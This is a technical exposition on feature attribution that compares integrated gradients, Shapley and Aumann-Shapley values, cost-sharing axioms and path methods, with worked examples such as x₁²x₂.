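The limit is easy to follow on x₁²x₂. Split each feature into k equal players, so that each player of feature 1 moves x₁ by 3/k and each player of feature 2 moves x₂ by 2/k. A coalition with i players of feature 1 and j players of feature 2 is worth 18i²j/k³. The factor i² counts the ordered pairs of feature 1 players, including the pairs that match a player with itself. A self-pair combines with a player of feature 2 into a unanimity game for two players, one from each feature, so feature 1 gets half.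 Any other pair gives a unanimity game for three players, two of whom belong to feature 1, so feature 1 gets two thirds. Self-pairs are a fraction 1/k of all pairs when everyone is present, and feature 1's total is therefore

18 · [(1/k) · ½ + (1 − 1/k) · ⅔] = 12 − 3/k.

| Players per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 11.97 | 6.03 |
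| Limit | 12 | 6 |

Splitting feature 2 alone would change nothing, because F is linear in x₂.

The Shapley value thus depends on how finely a dataset divides a feature. Suppose x₁ is a household's income. One dataset may list it as a single number and another as two equal salaries. The Shapley value gives income 9 units in the first dataset and 10.5 in total in the second, while IG gives 12 in both.

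IG depends in a different way on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose x₁ is the side of a box's square base and x₂ is its height, so that F is the volume. If the dataset lists the area u = x₁² instead of the side, the function becomes ux₂ and IG changes from (12, 6) to (9, 9). The Shapley value is (9, 9) in both cases because the function's values at the corners are the same. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) makes the general point that a nonlinear change of a feature's scale bends IG's straight-line path but leaves the Shapley value unchanged.

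The derivation also assumes that a fraction of a feature's value is meaningful. Ward and colleagues note that adding half a player to a sports team is meaningless, but most machine learning models take continuous variables. Half an income, for example, is as meaningful as the whole. The assumption is harder to justify for a yes-or-no feature, because the model may never have been trained on an intermediate value.

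For the same reason, the 1974 theorem does not exclude (9, 9) as an attribution. The theorem concerns rules that give shares to coalitions of small players, in every game of the space, so it does not cover a rule that treats each feature as one indivisible player. Showing that IG is the only acceptable attribution method therefore requires more than this theorem.

*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a weaker account of the connection than the derivation above. It also writes the Aumann-Shapley value as an integral over perfect samples, but its theorem shows only that IG and this value have the same total over all features, as does every complete method. The paper then describes IG as a shortcut that may estimate the Shapley value of individual features inaccurately. For x₁²x₂, however, IG's result of (12, 6) is exact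 for divisible features, and would be an error only if the features were assumed to be indivisible.

The limit can exist even where the formula for IG fails. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), IG is undefined, but if each feature is split into k players, symmetry and efficiency give each feature 1/2 for every k, so the limit is (1/2, 1/2). A random coalition usually lies slightly to one side of the diagonal, where the function has derivatives. The more general formula that Neyman describes builds on this kind of perturbation by adding an infinitesimal disturbance to the perfect samples and changing the order of integration and differentiation. This extends the value to many games with kinks that matter.

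### When the two values agree

In a product of different features, such as x₁x₂x₃ with baseline zero, splitting the features does not change the division. The split produces many smaller products, each with one player from every feature, and dividing each of these equally still gives every feature a third. The Shapley totals are the same for every k, so they equal their limit. The totals also stay the same for a term in one variable, since all its players belong to one feature. A nonzero baseline makes no difference, because a multilinear function stays multilinear when written in terms of changes from the baseline. The two values therefore agree for every sum of a multilinear function and terms that each depend on one variable.

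Sun and Sundararajan prove the stronger result that this common value is the only method on this class of functions that satisfies additivity, dummy and three further axioms. Their version of dummy is local, so a feature gets zero if F does not depend on it between the baseline and the input. The additional axioms are:

- Conditional nonnegativity: if F never falls as feature i increases between the baseline and the input, a rise in feature i gets no negative share and a fall gets no positive share.
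- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged.
- Anonymity: relabelling the features relabels the attributions in the same way.

Additivity and dummy alone determine the attributions for terms in one variable, so the rest of the proof concerns the multilinear part. The values of a multilinear function at the corners of the box between baseline and input determine the function throughout the box. Sun and Sundararajan show that additivity, local dummy and conditional nonnegativity allow only weighted averages over orders of arrival, with weights that may differ from one box to another. Affine scale invariance makes the weights the same for every box, since a change of units and zero points turns one box into another. Anonymity then gives all orders equal weight, which yields the Shapley value. IG satisfies the same axioms, so it must equal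 the Shapley value for multilinear functions.

The agreement has a computational benefit. The Shapley formula for a product of n features can require the function's value at all 2ⁿ corners, but Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm that takes on the order of n² steps per feature. For three features that move from r to s, the share of feature 1 in their product is

(s₁ − r₁) · (2r₂r₃ + 2s₂s₃ + r₂s₃ + s₂r₃)/6.

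In the earlier example of the importing firm, this formula and its counterparts assign about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the foreign price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to the actual rise of 86.

Every finite game also has a multilinear function, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. It gives the expected worth of the coalition that forms when each player i joins independently with probability pᵢ. Integrating the function's partial derivatives along the diagonal gives the game's Shapley value. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), only the full coalition has a positive worth, so Owen's function is 18p₁p₂ and the integral gives (9, 9). IG applies the same integral to 18p₁²p₂. The two functions have the same values at the corners, but in Owen's function p₁ is the probability that feature 1 is fully present, while in IG's it is the proportion of feature 1 that is present.

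### When they differ

The size of the disagreement depends on the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how the effect of one feature changes with the other. With two features, the straight line from baseline to input cuts the rectangle between them into two triangles. The path that changes feature 1 first and then feature 2 follows the other two sides of one triangle. By Green's theorem (the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem), feature 2's share on this path exceeds its share on the straight line by the integral of the mixed derivative over that triangle.

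For x₁²x₂, the mixed derivative is 2x₁. Its integral is 12 over the triangle below the diagonal and 6 over the triangle above. Feature 2 gets 6 on the straight line, 6 + 12 = 18 when it changes last and 6 − 6 = 0 when it changes first. The average over the two orders is 9, which exceeds the straight-line value because the mixed derivative grows with x₁ and large values of x₁ lie mostly below the diagonal. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is constant, so its integrals over the two triangles are equal and the average over the orders matches the straight-line value.

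Sun and Sundararajan use these triangles to prove that the two values agree for every baseline and input only when F is in their class. If the values always agree, the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles in every rectangle. When a rectangle is divided into four equal quarters, this also holds in the two quarters that the diagonal crosses. Removing those quarters shows that the integrals over the other two are equal. Chains of such rectangles connect small neighbourhoods of distant points, so the mixed derivative must be the same everywhere. With more than two features, the same argument applies to each pair while the others are held fixed. F must therefore be the sum of a multilinear function and terms that each depend on a single variable.

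The condition "for every baseline and input" is essential. The function x₁²x₂² is outside the class, yet with baseline zero the Shapley value and IG agree on it at every input, since both give half to each feature. They disagree when the baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (2, 1). The function rises by 4, which the Shapley value divides into (1.5, 2.5) and IG into about (1.17, 2.83).

Outside the class, both methods satisfy all five axioms, so choosing between them requires another condition. Friedman and Moulin's theorems use average-cost pricing for one method and demand monotonicity for the other. But Sun and Sundararajan warn that axioms which separate two methods over all functions may not separate them for a particular function. They cite J. Redekop's 1996 observation that the Aumann-Shapley method is also monotone in demand when the cost function is convex. Similarly, for x₁²x₂ with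 baseline zero, the Aumann-Shapley shares are ⅔x₁²x₂ and ⅓x₁²x₂, and neither falls when its own feature increases. Monotonicity is therefore a reason to prefer (9, 9) to (12, 6) only if one cares how the method treats other functions.

Ward and colleagues apply Stokes' theorem to a smaller class of functions, made up of terms in one variable and products of two features. For the terms in one variable, the mixed derivatives are zero, so every path gives the same shares. For the products, the mixed derivatives are constant. The proof pairs each order of the features with its reverse, and the contributions from the surfaces between these two paths and the straight line cancel. One order and its reverse are therefore enough to compute the Shapley value of such a function. This pairing does not work for x₁x₂x₃ with baseline zero, where the order 1, 2, 3 gives everything to feature 3 and the reverse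 order gives everything to feature 1. Feature 2 gets nothing from the pair, although its Shapley share is a third. The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values still agree on this function, but the proof needs all six orders.

Ward and colleagues also tested how much the methods can differ on a trained model. They generated 600 points with two correlated features, clustered along the diagonal, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to separate two classes. Since a tree's output changes in jumps, they used an extension of IG that divides the jumps along the straight line. Both this method and the Shapley value gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then retrained the model with extra points spread evenly over the plane. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value gave feature 1 more than twice as much credit as feature 2 for some inputs, and with 200, up to six times as much. The straight-line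 attributions changed much less.

Ward and colleagues, who work at Zest AI, recommend the straight line when there is no reason to prefer another path, because it usually stays closer to the training data. The experiment supports their claim that the Shapley value is more sensitive to what a model does far from the data. It does not show that the stable answer is better, because the true boundary between the classes was asymmetric away from the diagonal, and the model learned about that asymmetry from the extra points.

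### Large populations

Aumann and Shapley had large populations in mind. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) returns to this setting to identify which members of a population account for a collective outcome, such as the attention a topic receives on a social network. The method is intended for simulations whose agents are language models. Each agent has a few numerical features, and an indicator f turns the features of all agents into one number. An agent's share is the sum of the IG attributions of its features.

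The paper checks that these shares satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, but the ordinary Shapley value satisfies them too, so these axioms do not single out the integral. The uniqueness result the paper cites applies to non-atomic games, uses positivity in place of dummy, and treats each agent as a continuum of "participation units". An agent that cannot participate partially does not fit this description. But the Shapley value should already be close to the integral if the population is large, the indicator is smooth and no agent has much influence, because the agents themselves are then the small players.

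One of the indicators is log(1 + ABC), where A, B and C are the population averages of three features: reach (based on followers), activity (posts) and resonance (replies received). With baseline zero, the integral has a closed form. If agent i's features are aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ, its share is

⅓ · (aᵢ/Σⱼaⱼ + bᵢ/Σⱼbⱼ + cᵢ/Σⱼcⱼ) · f.

Each factor accounts for a third of the outcome, and the agents divide that third in proportion to their features. Computing the shares of a million agents this way took about 9 milliseconds on one computer, compared with about 930 seconds for a Shapley estimate from 1,000 samples. Part of the speedup comes from solving the integral by hand, which is not possible for every indicator.

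For other indicators, the paper averages the gradient at the midpoints of K equal steps along the line. Each step takes one gradient computation for all agents together. For 10,000 agents, the relative error against the closed form was 0.4% with K = 5, 0.1% with K = 10, about 0.01% with K = 30 and about 0.0001% with K = 300. The error falls roughly as 1/K², the theoretical rate of the midpoint rule for smooth functions. These figures do not apply to less smooth models, since Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% for neural networks.

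The population of more than a million consists of real people, although the title suggests otherwise. The data cover 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026, while the simulated populations have only 10, 20 and 1,000 agents. In the two smaller simulations, the ranking of agents was similar to the ranking by a sampled Shapley value. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 and 0.96. The paper also reports that the top ten agents overlapped completely in the smaller of these simulations, but this was inevitable because it had only ten agents. The Shapley estimate was too slow to compute for 1,000 agents, so the simulations do not test the agreement where the theory predicts it should be closest.

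The main finding is that small samples can misrepresent which users matter. For one technology topic, the 90% of users with the fewest followers received 76.4% of the attribution in the full population. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, members of the same group received only 52.0%. The paper proves that a single scaling factor can correct the individual shares when the indicator is an average over agents, but that no such factor exists for some other indicators. According to the paper, most of this gap comes from who is in the sample, and random samples of 100 did not reproduce the inflated share of popular users.

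The choice of baseline had a much larger effect than the numerical error. Replacing the zero baseline with the population average left the ranking of agents essentially unchanged, but using each user's first-day state reduced the rank correlation with the original ranking to 0.08.

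## Aumann-Shapley prices in cost sharing

The first practical use of the Aumann-Shapley value was to divide a telephone bill. An organisation buys telephone service in bulk, and many small users have to pay for it. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, looked for fair rates that would cover the whole cost. They treated the problem as a game with a continuum of players and used its Aumann-Shapley value to set the rates. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone billing. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) later proposed the same kind of price for dividing the cost of transporting cargo to several destinations.

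Aumann and Shapley's axioms concern coalitions, which have no obvious meaning to someone paying for calls. In 1982, two papers independently replaced them with axioms about costs and quantities. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, showed that exactly one procedure for setting unit costs has four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, proved a similar result and also accounted for the fact that prices both affect and depend on how much people buy. They showed that, for a general class of cost functions, there are prices at which the quantities people buy lead to those same prices.

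### Five axioms for prices

Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, gave another proof of the 1982 result. A producer makes m goods in quantities a = (a₁, …, aₘ) at a cost of F(a), where F(0) = 0. A price mechanism P sets a price Pᵢ(F, a) for each unit of good i, so the buyers of good i pay aᵢPᵢ(F, a) in total. If the goods are features and the baseline is zero, this payment is feature i's attribution. The axioms are:

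- Cost sharing: the payments add up to F(a).
- Additivity: if F = G + H, then P(F, a) = P(G, a) + P(H, a). If G is the cost of labour and H the cost of materials, one can price each separately and add the results.
- Rescaling: a change of units changes the price in proportion. The price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram, so the payment stays the same.
- Consistency: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₘ), then every good has the price that G gives for that total. Red and blue cars that cost the same to make have the same price.
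- Positivity: if F never falls as quantities increase between 0 and a, no price is negative.

The only price mechanism that satisfies all five is

Pᵢ(F, a) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (ta) dt,

the diagonal formula applied to prices.

Consistency is stronger than equal treatment of equal features because it also applies when quantities differ. If a firm makes three red cars and one blue one, the buyers of red cars must pay three quarters of the cost. The Shapley value does not always divide costs this way.

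### From polynomials to all smooth costs

For a single good, cost sharing alone fixes the price at the average cost, F(a)/a. Now take the cost (n₁x₁ + … + nₘxₘ)ᵏ, where the nᵢ are positive whole numbers. If one old unit of good i counts as nᵢ new ones, the cost becomes the kth power of a plain sum. By consistency, each new unit of any good then has price Sᵏ/S = Sᵏ⁻¹, where S = n₁a₁ + … + nₘaₘ. By rescaling, an old unit of good i has price nᵢSᵏ⁻¹.

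Every polynomial without a constant term is a linear combination of such powers, if some of the nᵢ may be zero, so additivity determines its prices. For x₁²x₂, one such combination is

6x₁²x₂ = (2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³.

At (3, 2), the four terms on the right contribute 128, −50, −54 and 0 to the price of good 1, and 64, −50, 0 and 4 to the price of good 2. The totals are 24 and 18. Dividing by 6 gives prices of 4 and 3, so the payments are 12 and 6, the same as under IG.

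Positivity extends the result to every function with continuous derivatives. Let R(x) = x₁ + … + xₘ, which gives every good a price of 1. If all the partial derivatives of a function D lie between −ε and ε, then εR + D and εR − D are both nondecreasing, so by positivity and additivity the prices under D also lie between −ε and ε. Polynomials can approximate any cost function F and its derivatives arbitrarily closely, and the prices under these polynomials must then approach the prices under F. The same continuity covers the case nᵢ = 0, as the limit of small positive weights. The axioms therefore do not need to include dummy, since they already give a price of zero to any good that has no effect on cost.

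The argument does not cover functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. *Cost sharing* (2001) uses a different price rule, the Mertens mechanism, for cost functions without continuous derivatives.

Samet and Tauman also derive additivity from two axioms about products. Under separability, if a firm makes cars and shoes independently, the price of a car depends only on the cost of making cars. Under aggregation, the price of a bundle equals the sum of the prices of the goods in it. To derive additivity for F = G + H, they treat each good as a bundle of two products, one that affects only G and one that affects only H. By separability, the price of the first product depends only on G and the price of the second only on H. By aggregation, the price of the good is the sum of these two prices.

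### Marginal cost prices

Without cost sharing, the other four axioms still restrict the prices to

Pᵢ(F, a) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (ta) dμ(t),

where μ is a non-negative measure on [0, 1]. The same μ applies to every cost function and every good. These axioms thus already confine the method to the straight line from 0 to a, and cost sharing only makes every part of the line count equally.

If μ puts all its weight on t = 1, the price is the marginal cost at a, and the payments equal gradient times input.

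Samet and Tauman prove a uniqueness theorem for marginal cost pricing. They strengthen positivity to require nonnegative prices whenever F is nondecreasing near a, even if it decreases elsewhere. With additivity, rescaling and consistency, this leaves only constant multiples of marginal cost, and setting the price to 1 for F(x) = x fixes the constant. Gradient times input is therefore also the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms, but that set does not include completeness.

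Aumann-Shapley prices equal marginal cost prices for some classes of cost functions. *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions* (2002) proves that versions of Mirman and Tauman's axioms, including cost sharing, lead to marginal cost prices when costs are homogeneous and convex. For marginal cost prices to cover the cost, doubling all quantities must double the cost. Marginal cost is then the same along the whole line from 0 to a, so its average, the Aumann-Shapley price, equals its value at a, the marginal cost price.

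### Young's theorem on producer incentives

*Cost Allocation with Variable Production and the Shapley Value* (2019), a review of the field, distinguishes characterisations based on additivity from those based on monotonicity. The second kind began with a problem inside firms, where product managers can change how their goods are made and the way the firm allocates costs can affect which changes are profitable. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, argued that a method should reward efficiency, so that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its unit price falls too.

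Charging the same price for every unit violates this principle. Suppose a firm makes one unit of each of two goods, at a cost of 5 each, and charges each good's manager 5. The first manager reduces the cost of good 1 to 4, but the cost of good 2 rises to 9. The total is now 13, so each manager pays 6.5, and the first pays more despite having reduced the cost of good 1. Aumann-Shapley prices would be 4 and 9, because the price of a good depends only on its own marginal cost along the diagonal.

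Symmetric monotonicity extends the principle to comparisons between goods. If the marginal cost of good i under F is at most that of good j under G at all quantities up to a, then Pᵢ(F, a) ≤ Pⱼ(G, a). When i = j, this is the incentive condition. Young proved, without assuming additivity, that Aumann-Shapley pricing is the only method that covers costs and satisfies symmetric monotonicity.

The example F(x) = x₁²x₂ at (3, 2) shows how the comparison replaces additivity. The marginal cost of good 2 under F is x₁². This is also the marginal cost of good 1 under the simpler function G(x) = x₁³/3, so the two prices must be equal. To find the price under G, first consider a cost function that is always zero. Every good then has zero marginal cost, so all prices are equal, and they must be zero because they recover a total cost of zero. Good 2 also has zero marginal cost under G, so its price there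 is zero too. The three units of good 1 must therefore cover all of G(3, 2) = 9, at a price of 3 each. Hence the price of good 2 under F is also 3. Its two units cover 6 of the total cost of 18, which leaves 12 for good 1.

The comparison between different goods is essential. The Shapley rule, which gives (9, 9) in this example, also lowers a good's payment whenever its own marginal cost falls everywhere. But it sets the price of good 2 under F at 4.5 and the price of good 1 under G at 3, although the two marginal costs are the same. Comparing different goods depends on a view about fairness, because the incentive argument only supports comparing a good with its own past.

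### Later characterisations

Other authors characterised the same prices by adapting further ideas from finite games, several of which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list. Monderer and Neyman (1988) used a counterpart of Hart and Mas-Colell's potential, in this case a single function whose partial derivatives are the prices. For the cost function x₁²x₂, the potential is x₁²x₂/3, and its partial derivatives at (3, 2) are 4 and 3. McLean and colleagues (2004), in *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices*, combined the potential with a consistency condition on reduced cost functions, and also characterised a weighted version of the prices. Calvo and Santos (2000) used balanced contributions, which in a finite game means that player i loses as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, considered goods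 that come in whole units. Each unit is a player in an ordinary Shapley game, and a buyer pays for the units they consume. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), the charges are 11 and 7. Sprumont's axioms concern buyers who merge or split, and Albizuri and colleagues (2014) combined such axioms with monotonicity.

### Three ways to fill demands

Aumann-Shapley has two main alternatives among the additive methods that satisfy dummy. One is the Shapley-Shubik method, which gives (9, 9) by applying the Shapley formula to stand-alone costs, the cost of serving each group of buyers without the others.

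The other rival is serial cost sharing, which Moulin and Shenker proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992) for n people who demand different amounts of the same good. The person with the lowest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of the cost of nq₁ units, as if everyone had asked for q₁. The person with the next lowest demand, q₂, pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising all the remaining demands to q₂. This continues until all demands are met. A person's payment therefore does not depend on the size of any larger demand.

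Suppose producing Q units costs Q³, and two people ask for 1 and 2 units. The total cost is 27. Under serial cost sharing, the first person pays half the cost of two units, which is 4, and the second pays 4 + (27 − 8) = 23. Aumann-Shapley charges the average cost of 9 per unit, so they pay 9 and 18. Under Shapley-Shubik, the first person adds 1 to the cost when joining first and 19 when joining second, so they pay the average, 10, and the second person pays the remaining 17.

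Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, relates each method to a way of rationing a scarce good. In this account, production starts at zero and fills the demands gradually, and each person pays for the cost increases that their own deliveries cause. Filling all demands in proportion gives Aumann-Shapley. Giving everyone equal amounts until their demands are met gives serial cost sharing. Filling one person's whole demand before starting on the next, in random order, gives Shapley-Shubik.

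This also extends serial cost sharing to different goods. For the cost function x₁²x₂ and demands (3, 2), both quantities first rise together from 0 to 2. This costs 8, of which 16/3 is charged to good 1 and 8/3 to good 2. The quantity of good 1 then rises alone from 2 to 3, and good 1 is charged the remaining 10. The total charges are about 15.3 for good 1 and 2.7 for good 2, but they depend on the units. If the unit of good 1 were one and a half times as large, both demands would be 2, the quantities would rise together throughout, and the charges would be 12 and 6.

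### Friedman and Moulin's incompatibility result

Friedman and Moulin compare these methods on four axioms. Scale invariance and average-cost pricing correspond to Samet and Tauman's rescaling and consistency. Demand monotonicity means that a person who asks for more does not pay less. Under the upper bound, when everyone wants the same good, a person never pays more than it would cost to give everyone the amount that this person asked for.

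| Method | Payments for 27 | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average-cost pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 9, 18 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shapley-Shubik | 10, 17 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serial | 4, 23 | no | yes | yes | no |

The cost function Q³ illustrates the upper bound. If both people asked for one unit, the total cost would be 8. Under Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, the person who asks for one unit pays more than 8 because the other asks for two.

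A different cost function shows how Aumann-Shapley violates demand monotonicity. Let F(x₁, x₂) = 16x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). This cost never falls as either quantity rises, and doubling both quantities doubles it, so the Aumann-Shapley prices are the marginal costs. When the first buyer's demand rises from 1 to 3 while the second buyer's stays at 1, the payments change as follows:

| Method | Demands 1 and 1, cost 8 | Demands 3 and 1, cost 12 |
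|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 4, 4 | 3, 9 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Serial | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |

Under Aumann-Shapley, the first buyer gets three times as much and pays less. The larger demand tilts the diagonal towards good 1, so there is more of good 1 along it for each unit of good 2. Another unit of good 1 then adds less to the cost, and the price falls from 4 to 1. The jump in the derivatives of F at the origin is not the cause, because a payment can also fall under the smoother function 216x₁²x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which has continuous derivatives. There, raising the first demand from 2 to 5 lowers that buyer's payment from 32 to 25.

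Therefore, no additive method satisfying dummy can meet all four axioms. Aumann-Shapley is the only such method that satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing, and it fails demand monotonicity. Friedman and Moulin also prove the stronger result that the only compatible combinations of two or more of the axioms are the three pairs that these methods satisfy. Average-cost pricing thus conflicts with demand monotonicity even if the method is allowed to depend on the units of measurement.

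The case for demand monotonicity is strongest when people choose their demands, because without it a buyer could pay less by asking for more than they need. Input features, such as pixels, are not agents who choose their values, so this argument does not apply directly to attribution. But it might still seem odd if increasing a feature's value lowered its credit when the increase can only raise the output.

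### What cost sharing takes for granted

Moulin and Vohra's definitions in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003) require that costs never fall as demand grows, that zero demand costs nothing, and that no one pays a negative amount. These assumptions are natural for costs but not for neural networks.

Moulin and Vohra's theorem shows that, when demands come in whole units, every additive method is a weighted average of simple ones. A simple method raises the demands from zero to their final levels in a series of steps and charges each increase in cost to one designated person. Neither the steps nor the designated people depend on the cost function. Without dummy, the person charged need not be the one whose demand rises, so the theorem also covers methods that divide the total cost in fixed proportions. Moulin and Vohra note that some prices in practice reflect differences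 in cost and others do not. Post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters despite the difference in cost, but charge more for international mail. If dummy holds, each step raises one person's demand and charges that person. Friedman's 2004 representation theorem extends this result to divisible goods.

The weights in these averages are non-negative only because the payments must be. Suppose two people each demand one unit, and a rule takes twice the payments from the order 1, 2 and subtracts the payments from the order 2, 1. This rule covers the cost and satisfies additivity and dummy. But if the cost is x₁x₂, person 2 pays 1 in the first order and person 1 pays 1 in the second, so the rule charges −1 to person 1 and 2 to person 2. The assumption of non-negative payments is enough to exclude this rule.

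The zero baseline is equally restrictive because every demand starts at zero and can only rise, whereas a feature may lie below its baseline value. The condition F(0) = 0 also excludes fixed costs, which arise before anything is produced. Attribution avoids that problem by dividing only the change F(x) − F(x′), but a firm must recover its fixed costs. Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, alter the axioms slightly to allow for such costs.

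An axiom that requires all shares to be nonnegative cannot extend to functions that decrease. For example, completeness, additivity and dummy force shares of 2 and −1 for 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1). Samet and Tauman allow any continuously differentiable F with F(0) = 0, including functions that decrease, but their version of positivity avoids this problem by requiring nonnegative prices only when F never decreases between 0 and a.

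## Path methods and the missing positivity condition

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that, as in cost sharing, only methods based on paths satisfy a few basic axioms for attribution in neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that this claim is false as stated, but true for smooth models if an axiom about the signs of attributions is added.

### Path methods

Let γ be a path from the baseline to the input, so that γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. At time t, F changes at the rate Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t), where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. The path method for γ gives each feature its own term of this sum, added up over the whole path:

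Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The straight line gives IG. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), other paths divide the 18 units differently:

| Path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ changes first, then x₂ | 0 | 18 |
| x₂ changes first, then x₁ | 18 | 0 |
| Average of these two | 9 | 9 |
| Straight line (3t, 2t) | 12 | 6 |
| Curve (3t, 2t²) | 9 | 9 |

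The average over the two orders is the Shapley value. The curve in the last row divides x₁²x₂ the same way, but it is a different method. For x₁x₂ at the same input, the curve gives (2, 4), while the Shapley value gives (3, 3).

Sun and Sundararajan found that, for multilinear functions, every path method agrees with some weighted average over the orders in which the variables are changed. For x₁x₂, the curve agrees with an average that puts weight 1/3 on changing x₂ first and 2/3 on changing x₁ first. The same weights do not match the curve for x₁²x₂, which is not multilinear, because they would give (6, 12).

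All path methods satisfy completeness by the same line-integral argument as IG. They also satisfy linearity, dummy and implementation invariance because they use only the partial derivatives of F. These properties hold even if the path is indirect, so a feature may overshoot its input value or move back and forth.

A path is monotone if no feature moves backwards along it. Sundararajan and colleagues state that all path methods satisfy sensitivity(a), but this holds only for monotone paths. A counterexample is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and a path that goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). F stays at 0 until the last step, when x₂ falls from 1 to 0 and F rises to 1. The method therefore attributes the whole increase to feature 2, although only feature 1 differs between baseline and input.

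An ensemble of path methods averages the attributions over a probability distribution on paths. The distribution may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on F. Guided IG is a variant of IG that uses the model's gradients to choose its path, so it is not an ensemble in this sense. It can take different paths for different models, so it does not satisfy linearity in general.

### Friedman's theorem

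Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. The result holds for cost functions with continuous derivatives, under the usual cost-sharing assumptions, including non-negative payments.

The origin of the paths is easiest to see when goods come in whole units, the case that Moulin and Vohra treat as a network flow. The possible quantities form a grid, and each edge adds one unit of one good. If good i has the same marginal costs under two cost functions, the difference between the functions does not depend on the quantity of good i. By additivity and dummy, the payment for good i is then the same under both. This payment is a weighted sum of good i's marginal costs, with one weight for each edge along which good i increases.

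None of these weights can be negative. If one were, the payment for good i would be negative under a cost function that gives good i a positive marginal cost on that edge and zero on every other edge. Adding a high enough price per unit of the other goods ensures that the total cost never falls, and by dummy this does not change the payment for good i. The definition of a method rules out negative payments.

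The payments must also add up to the final cost, whatever the costs at intermediate points. The cost at an intermediate point enters the total with a plus sign for each edge leading in and a minus sign for each edge leading out. It cancels only if the weights on the edges leading in have the same sum as the weights on the edges leading out. The weights therefore behave like one unit of water flowing from zero to the final demands. Such a flow can be split into monotone routes, and the amount of water on each route is its probability. Moulin and Vohra's proof takes more work because they do not assume the dummy axiom.

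Friedman concludes in an earlier working paper that, to find the lowest payment any such method could assign to a buyer, it is enough to search single paths, because an average is never lower than its lowest member. The 2004 paper also studies consistency, which relates the shares in a problem to those in smaller problems where some agents have left. The two-agent Aumann-Shapley method has only one consistent extension to more agents, while the two-agent Shapley-Shubik method has several, of which only one is both anonymous and scale invariant.

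### The 2017 claim

Proposition 2 of the IG paper states that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues refer to Friedman for a proof, and add that cost sharing is the same problem as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

Sun and Sundararajan were more cautious in 2011. They pointed out that attribution drops the requirement that the function never decreases, and wrote only that they suspected that a counterpart of Friedman's theorem exists. None of their results relied on it.

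In the proposition, "path methods" must include ensembles, because an average of methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them. The paths must also be monotone, because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths. The 2017 text mentions paths that move monotonically between the two points, but its formal definition omits this condition.

In the talk that accompanied their paper, Lundstrom and colleagues listed the differences between the two settings:

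| | Cost sharing | Image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Function | never decreases | may rise or fall |
| Smoothness | continuous derivatives | continuous, possibly with kinks |
| Baseline | zero | any image |
| Shares | never negative | any sign |

A change of coordinates takes care of the baseline, and kinks need a separate argument. The proposition is false because of the last row. Consider F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and a path that goes once around the square before it finishes:

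| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

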